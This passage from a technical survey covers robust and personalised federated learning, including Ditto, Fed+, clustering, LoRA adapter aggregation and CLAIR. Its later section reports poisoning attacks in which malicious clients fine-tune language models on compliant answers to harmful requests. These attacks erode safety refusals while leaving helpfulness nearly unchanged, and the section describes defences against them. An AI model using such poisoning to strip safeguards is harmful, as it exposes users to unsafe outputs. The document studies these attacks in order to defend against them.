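Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, let each client train two models. The clients first update a shared model w in the usual way. Each client then trains a personal model v, which never leaves the device, to minimise

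Fᵢ(v) + (γ/2)·‖v − w‖²

where Fᵢ is the client's own loss and γ sets how strongly the personal model is tied to the shared one. With γ = 0 the client trains alone, and as γ grows, v approaches w. In the mean-estimation problem, this is the same as a collaboration level of γ/(1 + γ). The server can produce w by plain averaging or with a robust rule, and clients send nothing beyond their usual updates.

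Li and colleagues also derived the best γ for estimating a mean. With no attackers it is s/h, which is 2.81 in the example above and again corresponds to a λ of 0.74. In their model, attackers send random values around the same centre as the honest clients, but with a wider spread. If 100 of the 600 clients are attackers and their spread is ten times as wide, the best λ falls only to 0.73, because random errors mostly cancel when the server averages them. The formula is therefore of little use for attackers that all push in the same direction.

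Their experiments covered stronger attacks. The table shows accuracy on honest clients' test data, with w trained by plain averaging. In model replacement, attackers enlarge their updates to dominate the average. TERM makes accuracy more even by giving more weight to clients with high losses.

| Data, attack and share of attackers | Single shared model | Local-only | TERM | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
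| FEMNIST, none | 80.4% | 62.8% | 80.9% | 83.4% |
| FEMNIST, wrong labels, 20% | 77.3% | 62.0% | 63.6% | 80.2% |
| FEMNIST, wrong labels, 80% | 57.4% | 60.7% | 47.8% | 67.2% |
| FEMNIST, model replacement, 20% | 31.4% | 62.0% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| Clothing images, none | 91.1% | 87.6% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| Clothing images, model replacement, 50% | 27.5% | 87.6% | 13.1% | 87.3% |

Across all 20 settings on these two datasets, Ditto beat local-only training in 18 and lost by less than one point in the other two. Without an attack, it also made accuracy more uniform across clients. On FEMNIST, the standard deviation was 9 points, compared with 11 for the shared model and 15 for local-only training. TERM collapsed under attack because it gives more weight to clients with high losses, which include poisoned clients.

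However, Li and colleagues assumed that each client could tell whether an attack was strong, which might not be possible in practice. If the attack was strong, the client chose γ from smaller values, at most 0.2. Without that knowledge, a client might stay close to a ruined shared model.

Clipping the updates before averaging them improved Ditto in five of six tests on FEMNIST. When 10% of clients carried out model replacement, clipping raised Ditto's accuracy from 69.5% to 81.3%. At 20%, a single shared model with clipping fell to 6.1%, but Ditto with clipping reached 67.2%. The exception was the test in which 80% of clients had wrong labels, where clipping reduced Ditto's accuracy from 66.9% to 64.5%. All six tests included attackers, so they do not measure how much clipping lowers accuracy when every client is honest.

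*Robustness and Personalization in Federated Learning* (Kundu, Wynter and colleagues, 2020) introduced Fed+, a method with the robust rule built in. Each client starts a round from its own previous model, and a penalty pulls it towards a central model. In the version with a geometric median, the pull grows with the distance between the two models until that distance reaches δ, then stops growing. This limits the pull on an unusual client, and on any client whose central model an attacker has moved far away.

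The researchers were responding to a training failure that occurred without any attackers. In a task where clients learned to manage financial portfolios, replacing each client's model with the shared one caused sudden jumps in the client's parameters, and training collapsed. This happened with plain averaging, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median, but not with local-only training or Fed+.

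The choice of aggregation rule still mattered when clients had personal models. Kundu and colleagues divided MNIST among 50 clients, gave a fifth of them negatives of the images, and added noise to two digits for every client. Fed+ reached 76.2% with the geometric median, 69.4% with the mean and 52.3% with the coordinate-wise median.

### Learning only with similar clients

Ditto and Fed+ still tie every client to one central model. *Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning* (Werner, He and colleagues, 2023) lets clients learn only from those with similar gradients. As in the algorithm with a collaboration level, each client sends out its model and receives the gradients that all clients compute for it. The client takes its own gradient as a starting estimate v. It replaces any gradient farther than τ from v with v itself, then averages the resulting values to get a new v. It repeats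 this step several times.

Suppose seven clients send the updates 0, 2, 5, 8, 9, 12 and 48, and the radius is 5. The client that sent 8 starts with 5, 8, 9 and 12 inside its ball, and its estimate moves to their average, 8.5. The client that sent 48 has no other update inside its ball, so it keeps 48. If it is honest, the others cannot harm it, but it also gains nothing from them.

Werner and colleagues proved that, up to constants, the squared error of client i's estimate is at most

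σ²/nᵢ + σ³/Δ + βσΔ

where nᵢ is the size of its cluster, σ² the variance within clusters, Δ the distance between clusters and β the share of Byzantine clients. The first term is the sampling error that would remain if the client knew its cluster exactly. The second is the cost of finding the cluster, and the third comes from attackers that place themselves just inside the ball. The theorem requires β to be small compared with the cluster's share of all clients, which rules out small clusters that attackers could outnumber.

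*Robust Federated Personalised Mean Estimation for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Managoli, Prabhakaran and Diggavi, 2025) studies that case. Each client has one observation with variance 1 and tries to estimate the mean of its own cluster. The server estimates each cluster's mean and how reliable that estimate is, and the client uses this to decide how much weight to give its own observation. If there are many clients in ten equal, well-separated clusters, and twice as many corrupted clients as one cluster has members, the average squared error is at most about 0.2, compared with 1 for clients that work alone. However, the attackers can concentrate on one cluster and cancel its entire gain.

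Werner and colleagues tested their method on MNIST with four clusters of 75 clients. In one task, each cluster's digits were rotated by a different multiple of 90 degrees. In the other, all clusters had the same kind of images but different labels for them.

| Method | Rotated digits | Different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Single shared model | 46.6% | 22.2% |
| Ditto | 62.0% | 61.7% |
| Local-only | 71.3% | 75.2% |
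| Clustering | 75.4% | 77.0% |
| Clustering with known groups | 84.7% | 85.1% |

Clustering beat local-only training by 4.1 and 1.8 points, far less than the 13.4 and 9.9 points possible with known groups. Ditto did worse than local-only training, which it would match at γ = 0, so its tie to the shared model was probably too strong for these tasks.

In the second task, clustering also limits each encoder to the data of 75 clients, even though all 300 clients had the same kind of images and could have trained one encoder together, with private heads for the different labels. On the turbofan data, the clustered version of FedRep avoided this loss of training data only because it put all four clients in one group.

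### Different levels for different layers

Using a single collaboration level λ can also limit representation learning. If the robust rule's output contains both a useful feature and an attacker's influence, lowering λ weakens both by the same factor.

Extending the mean-estimation example shows how much a client can lose by using a single collaboration level. Suppose that each client estimates two numbers, each with a sampling error of 11.25. The first is the same for all honest clients, and the second varies between them with a standard deviation of 10. With κ = 0.25, the best level is 0.8 for the first number and 0.08 for the second. Using these two levels reduces the total error bound from 22.5 to 12.6. If the client must use one level for both, the best choice is about 0.15, and the bound falls only to 19.2. Most of the possible gain is lost because the client has to collaborate less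 on the number it shares with the others to limit the error on the number that differs.

Sharing only the encoder amounts to setting λ to 1 for the encoder and 0 for the head, but that division may not suit every task. *FedCKA* (Verhoog, Ünal and Caesar, 2026) trains models to detect cars and other objects from cameras and laser sensors, and lets each client choose which layers to share. After local training, the client runs ten of its own samples through its new model and the previous shared one. It then scores each layer from 0 to 1 on how much the two models still treat the same samples as similar to one another. Layers that score below 0.25 stay private for that round, and the server averages the rest.

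Five clients each held driving data from different conditions. The scores below also run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Client's data | Training scenes | Local-only | FedRep | FedCKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, clear day | 265 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Boston, rainy day | 125 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Singapore, day | 226 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Singapore, clear night | 71 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
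| Singapore, rainy night | 13 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

FedCKA was the only federated method in the comparison that beat local-only training for all five clients, although the result in the last row comes from only three test scenes. FedRep kept 6.0% of the parameters private and FedCKA kept an average of 3.5%, so the difference in performance came from which layers stayed private. With FedCKA, clients mostly shared the head and often kept normalisation layers and some middle layers private, which is nearly the reverse of FedRep's division. One likely reason is that rain changes how the sensors record a car but not the car's label.

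Other recent methods make the division gradual. *Fed+* already allows a different δ for each layer, and in *FedLAFP* (2026) each client learns how to weight a shared and a private adapter in each layer. *Federated Ensemble Learning with Progressive Model Personalization* (2026) starts with a fully shared model and makes the deeper layers private in stages. It limits the size of these private layers so that clients with little data do not overfit.

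Clients can also choose their own partners instead of joining fixed clusters. *Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients* (2025) uses gradients to make this choice in each round. *Whom to Trust?* (2025) has clients exchange predictions on public data and gives each peer more weight on the kinds of examples it handles well. A client could then learn about a rare class from one peer and common classes from others.

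In *Beyond Parameter Space*, Konstantin, Zachow and Mukhopadhyay (2026) address Byzantine and faulty clients. Each client receives the others' models and keeps those whose predictive behaviour agrees with its own on its validation data. The researchers argue that distance between parameters is a poor way to choose models, since two models can have similar parameters and behave very differently. Their method outperformed nine others across five datasets when some clients added noise, reversed their parameters or sent random ones. These tests did not include backdoors, and a backdoored model could pass the check.

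Verhoog and colleagues did not test with attackers, and private layers could make robust aggregation harder. If five clients share a layer and one of them is Byzantine, the lowest possible κ for that layer is 1/3. If two honest clients keep the layer private, only three updates remain and the lowest possible κ rises to 1. The Byzantine client can always share every layer, so its influence is greatest on the layers that the fewest honest clients share.

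## Fine-tuning language models with shared low-rank adapters

Clients that fine-tune a large language model together usually share a low-rank adapter, a small trained change to a model whose weights stay frozen. An adapter has parts that correspond to an encoder and a head, so the conflict between robust selection and shared features can arise inside it. Clients can also write the same adapter in many ways, which adds a new problem.

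### How an adapter works

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) replaces a frozen weight matrix W₀ with

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a q × p matrix, then B is q × r and A is r × p. The rank r is small, and training changes only B and A. *FLoRIST* (2025) gives the example of an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, which contains about 67 million numbers. With r = 16, its adapter contains 262,144, or 1/256 as many. Clients with private text, such as hospitals, can therefore tune a large model together while sending only small updates.

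A turns the layer's input into r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a change in the layer's output. *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment* (He, Chen and Feng, 2026) interprets A as a shared representation of the input and B as each client's own way of using it. The rows of A span a subspace of the input space, and the part of the input orthogonal to that subspace has no effect on the adapter's output. Clients whose adapters share this subspace rely on the same r features, even if they use them differently. The frozen model already supplies many general features, so the adapter only has to add what else the clients' tasks need.

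### One adapter, many pairs of factors

The model uses only the product BA, but clients usually send the two factors separately. Suppose both factors are single numbers, and one client sends (1, 3) and another sends (3, 1). Both adapters equal 3, but if the server averages the factors, it gets (2, 2), an adapter of 4.

Distances between factors can also be misleading. The pairs (1, 4) and (4, 1) represent the same adapter but are about 4.2 apart, while (2, 4) represents an adapter twice as large but is only 1 away from (1, 4). Suppose three honest clients send (1, 4), a fourth sends (4, 1), and a Byzantine client sends (2, 4). With f = 1, Krum's scores are 0 for (1, 4), 2 for (2, 4) and 31 for (4, 1). If the server uses Multi-Krum and keeps four updates, it keeps the Byzantine update and drops the honest (4, 1), even though (4, 1) represents the same adapter as the other honest updates.

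For larger adapters, any invertible r × r matrix R gives another pair of factors with the same product, since (BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA. *LEAN* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that even reordering the r features can cause trouble, because two clients with identical data may learn the same adapter with its features in different orders.

This matters more when the clients' factors drift further apart, and clients normally limit the drift by starting each round from the same factors. Hu and colleagues had ten clients fine-tune an image model on photographs of flowers. In a single run of each method, averaging factors gave 12.12% accuracy and averaging products gave 99.25%. But Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, averaged the factors of language-model adapters and reached about 90% accuracy at sorting news stories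 into four topics.

A server can multiply each client's factors together before averaging, but the average of several rank-r products usually has a higher rank and requires sending more data back to the clients. Hu and colleagues calculate that for a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix and r = 64, eight clients' adapters together contain as many numbers as the full matrix.

Another solution is to freeze one factor. If both clients keep b = 2 while one sends a = 1 and the other sends a = 3, averaging the factors and averaging the products both give 4. *FLoRIST* describes a method that freezes A at its initial values and trains only B. This also makes clients' updates easier to compare, but the clients no longer learn a shared set of input features. *CFLoRA* (Ma, 2026) instead divides the r features into two groups each round. Clients train B for one group and A for the other, so every product has one fixed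 factor and the average is exact.

Robust rules can also raise the rank. For example, the 2 × 2 products [[1, 1], [1, 1]], [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [0, 1]] each have rank 1, but their coordinate-wise median is [[1, 0], [0, 1]], which has rank 2.

Clients with different data can learn adapters in different subspaces. In *Subspace-Constrained Federated Learning with Low-Rank Adaptation*, Senarath, Asif and Muralitharan (2026) penalised clients for leaving a common reference subspace. In tests with ten clients and two language models, the penalty raised the overlap between subspaces from 0.958–0.991 to about 0.9999. It also gave the best accuracy on one of the models, RoBERTa-large. However, the penalty could discourage a client from adding a feature that the reference subspace lacks.

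### Recovering the shared subspace

CLAIR, a method from He and colleagues, works with whole weight matrices, so it does not matter how clients factor their adapters. It assumes that client k's true weights are W₀ + BₖAₖ, and that the rows of Aₖ span nearly the same subspace for most clients, while Bₖ can differ. The remaining clients, which the researchers call contaminated, can be attackers or honest clients whose tasks have little in common with the others'.

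Each client first trains alone and sends its adapted weights, Ŵₖ. The server then takes four steps:

1. It subtracts the weights of every pair of clients, which cancels W₀. For two uncontaminated clients, what remains is roughly (Bⱼ − Bₖ)A, whose rows lie in the shared subspace.
2. It splits these differences into a low-rank part, from which it estimates the subspace, and a sparse part that is nonzero for only some pairs.
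3. It measures how much of each pair's difference lies outside the subspace. A client stays in the group if this amount is small for at least half of its pairs.
4. It gives each client in the group the weights ŴₖP + W̄(I − P), where P projects onto the subspace and W̄ is the group's average.

Each client therefore keeps its own way of using the shared features, and averaging reduces the noise in everything else. An attacker that stayed within the subspace would pass the third step but could do little harm, because the other clients keep their own weights there.

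If estimation errors are spread evenly and the server knows the subspace, a group of c clients reduces each member's expected squared error to 1 − (c − 1)(p − r)/(cp) times its local-only value. With 12 clients, p = 50 and r = 2, this factor is 0.12.

He and colleagues checked this on simulated linear models with 40% of the clients contaminated. With 20 clients and 50 × 50 matrices, the mean squared error across all clients, including the contaminated ones, was 10.0 for local-only training, 4.7 for CLAIR and 213 for plain averaging. The formula also predicts 4.7 for CLAIR if the contaminated clients kept their local models. Averaging only the uncontaminated clients still gave an error of 201, because it mixed their different Bₖ. CLAIR failed to exclude about a quarter of the contaminated clients in this setting, but the reported accuracy implies that it rejected almost no uncontaminated ones.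 With five clients and 10 × 10 matrices, it barely improved on local-only training.

### When recovery is possible

To identify the contaminated clients, the proof requires most clients to be uncontaminated. It also requires the uncontaminated clients' Bₖ to differ from one another in all r directions, a form of client diversity. If these Bₖ were all the same, their differences would be zero and would give no information about the subspace.

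The theorem on recovering the subspace is much stricter, requiring r times the share of client pairs that include a contaminated client to be below 1/16. For r = 2 and many clients, at most about 1.6% of clients can be contaminated, compared with 40% in the simulations. CLAIR may still work when contamination is far above this limit, but the theorem does not explain why.

The low-rank part must also not be dominated by a few pairs of clients, which is a problem for rare features. In the two-feature example, eight clients' models depend on feature 1 and two clients' models depend on feature 2. CLAIR penalises both the sparse part and the low-rank part, and without noise the outcome depends on the ratio of the sparse penalty to the low-rank penalty. If the ratio is above 1/4, CLAIR treats the difference between the groups as a shared direction and keeps all ten clients. If the ratio is below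 1/4, it treats the difference as contamination and excludes the two minority clients.

If m of n clients shared the unusual feature, the threshold would be 1/√(m(n − m)), so one unusual client among ten would need a ratio above 1/3. The ratio thus plays much the same role as f in a robust aggregation rule. Two attackers who agreed with each other would get into the group at the same setting as two honest clients. A mistake does less harm than in the earlier example, though, because an excluded client can keep the model it trained alone.

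### The text-copying experiment

He and colleagues also tested CLAIR on a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with two attention blocks and adapters of rank 3. Each sequence of 64 symbols contained the same passage twice, and the model had to use the first copy to predict the second. Nine clients learned this task, and a tenth sent a model adapted to a mismatched copying task. The nine clients' data was either similar or varied in letter frequency and passage length. The table shows the nine clients' average accuracy over 100 repetitions.

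| Method | Similar data | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| Local-only | 78.27% | 77.77% |
| Plain average of all ten | 62.94% | 75.96% |
| Average of the nine | 79.17% | 76.96% |
| CLAIR | 78.48% | 77.90% |

CLAIR correctly identified the contaminated tenth client in both cases and avoided the damage that this client did to the plain average. But CLAIR beat local-only training by only 0.2 and 0.1 percentage points. Sharing could add little, since even averaging only the other nine clients gained just 0.9 points when their data was similar. When their data differed, that average did worse than local-only training, so excluding the contaminated client was not enough.

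The clients combined their models only once, after training, so the experiment does not show how CLAIR would affect a representation that develops over many rounds. The tenth client made no attempt to avoid detection. The researchers set the detection threshold at 0.5 for similar data and 0.01 for different data, but an operator might not know which kind of data the clients have.

### Robust rules and safety training

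A language model can also lose its tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) tested whether robust rules prevent this when some clients train on examples of a model complying with such requests. They fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter model Llama2-7B with ten clients, three of them malicious. Three clients took part in each of 100 rounds.

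Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on the newer Llama3.1-8B in *Safe-FedLLM*. The table shows the percentage of responses to harmful requests that an automated classifier judged safe. The honest clients' data came from either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat, two collections of real conversations. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates keep pointing in the same direction as each other's. The Krum row shows results for Krum on Llama2 and Multi-Krum on Llama3.1.

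| Server's rule | Llama2, LMSYS-Chat | Llama2, WildChat | Llama3.1, LMSYS-Chat | Llama3.1, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 66.2% | 43.3% | 75.8% | 53.9% |
| Plain average | 26.0% | 12.3% | 14.8% | 7.9% |
| Krum | 27.9% | 9.4% | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 26.4% | 14.0% | 11.4% | 6.0% |
| DnC | 25.4% | 7.1% | 16.9% | 6.4% |
| FoolsGold | 25.0% | 11.0% | 18.1% | 7.7% |

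No rule recovered more than six percentage points, and in the last column all of them did worse than plain averaging. Ye and colleagues report in their abstract that existing defences improved safety by at most 4%, but DnC gained 15 points in one test when safety was measured by searching for refusal phrases. Even in that test, safety remained far below its level without an attack. The attack hardly affected helpfulness on ordinary questions. With LMSYS-Chat, the helpfulness score was 4.19 out of 10 without the attack and 4.14 with it, so an operator who checked only helpfulness would have missed the damage.

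The small number of clients per round made the task harder. In about 18% of rounds, at least two of the three participants were malicious, and no robust rule can be expected to work with a malicious majority. But Ye and colleagues also compared the updates of all ten clients in a more varied group, six honest and four malicious, and found no separate clusters. Krum gave zero weight to two of the honest clients. According to the researchers, the updates are similar because both kinds of client teach the model to answer in detail without refusing.

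The malicious clients followed the normal training procedure and changed only their data. An honest client with unfiltered text could therefore send nearly the same update. *FedDetox* (2026) addresses this case, in which clients unknowingly spread toxic content from their data.

### Defences beyond distance

In Ye and colleagues' own defence, the server repairs the model after training by fine-tuning the final adapter on 1,000 examples of safe and ordinary responses. When another language model wrote the examples, this raised the share of safe responses in the first column of the table from 26.0% to 84.2%, without reducing helpfulness. The server doesn't need to reject any client, but it must know what kind of behaviour to repair.

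Tao and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled changes to B in the model's first layer to recognise malicious updates. Their best version restored the safe share on Llama3.1-8B to 77.1% with LMSYS-Chat and 51.4% with WildChat, close to the levels without an attack. A classifier can work where the distance-based rules failed because it can use labels to find a small but consistent difference between two groups, even when larger differences within each group hide it.

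The classifier's training examples came from the same datasets as the clients' data, so it may do worse against unfamiliar attacks. It also requires clients to start from the same random initialisation used in its training, probably because changes to B are hard to compare when clients start from different A. The classifier may not work with another model, and it becomes less precise as training changes the updates. To avoid this loss of precision, the best version has each client train a second adapter used only for detection. A Byzantine client could train that adapter on harmless data, so this version depends on attackers following the procedure.

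Li and colleagues' defence compares clients by their products BA, so (1, 4) and (4, 1) count as the same adapter. A graph neural network then gives less weight to clients that do not fit the pattern of relationships among the others. The table shows accuracy under attack on two topic-classification tasks, for models with about 0.5 and 1.2 billion parameters.

| Rule | News, 0.5B | News, 1.2B | Questions, 0.5B | Questions, 1.2B |
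|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 85.68% | 89.16% | 54.13% | 62.52% |
| FoolsGold | 88.00% | 89.63% | 60.40% | 65.51% |
| FLTrust | 87.47% | 90.23% | 56.54% | 64.64% |
| Li and colleagues | 88.95% | 91.44% | 61.12% | 66.54% |

The new method beat the best alternative every time, but only by about one point. The comparison does not separate the benefit of using products from the benefit of the neural network, and it omits plain averaging.

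### Sharing adapters without averaging

Hu and colleagues avoid averaging during training. In their method, LEAN, the server keeps a library of adapter pieces, each consisting of one column of B and the matching row of A. A client receives a random selection, trains it on its own data and returns it, and other clients later train the same pieces further. In a test with ten clients, each with flower photographs mostly from one or two classes, LEAN reached 69.85% accuracy, compared with 3.71% for averaging the products of B and A.

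The researchers assume that every client is honest, which they say avoids having to distinguish Byzantine clients from honest ones with different data. LEAN would be difficult to protect with the rules described so far. Only one client trains a given piece at a time, so the server has no other versions to compare it with, and a client can return a piece with arbitrarily large values. The same freedom to change a piece without other clients' agreement lets clients with unusual data contribute.

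### From small models to larger ones

Robust rules seem likely to fail to protect safety training in larger models too. The failure appeared in two generations of Llama models, and its proposed cause, that honest and malicious clients have similar training goals, does not depend on model size. Attacks on ordinary accuracy may be easier to resist. *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model, with a trimmed mean. The worst attacks reduced accuracy by about 1% on one task and 7–8% on two others.

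CLAIR's results are harder to extrapolate to large pre-trained models, which may need less help from other clients than a two-block Transformer, or may have more specialised features to share. The computation also grows quickly. For ten clients and a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, the 45 pairwise differences contain about three billion numbers, and a large model has many such matrices.

There is even less evidence on how much robust rules harm honest clients. With WildChat data and no attackers, Ye and colleagues found that the rules lowered the helpfulness score from 4.75 to between 4.36 and 4.70. But all ten clients drew their data from the same collection, so no client was the only source of a skill. A better test would, for instance, give two of the ten clients all the examples in one language and measure the model's performance in that language separately.
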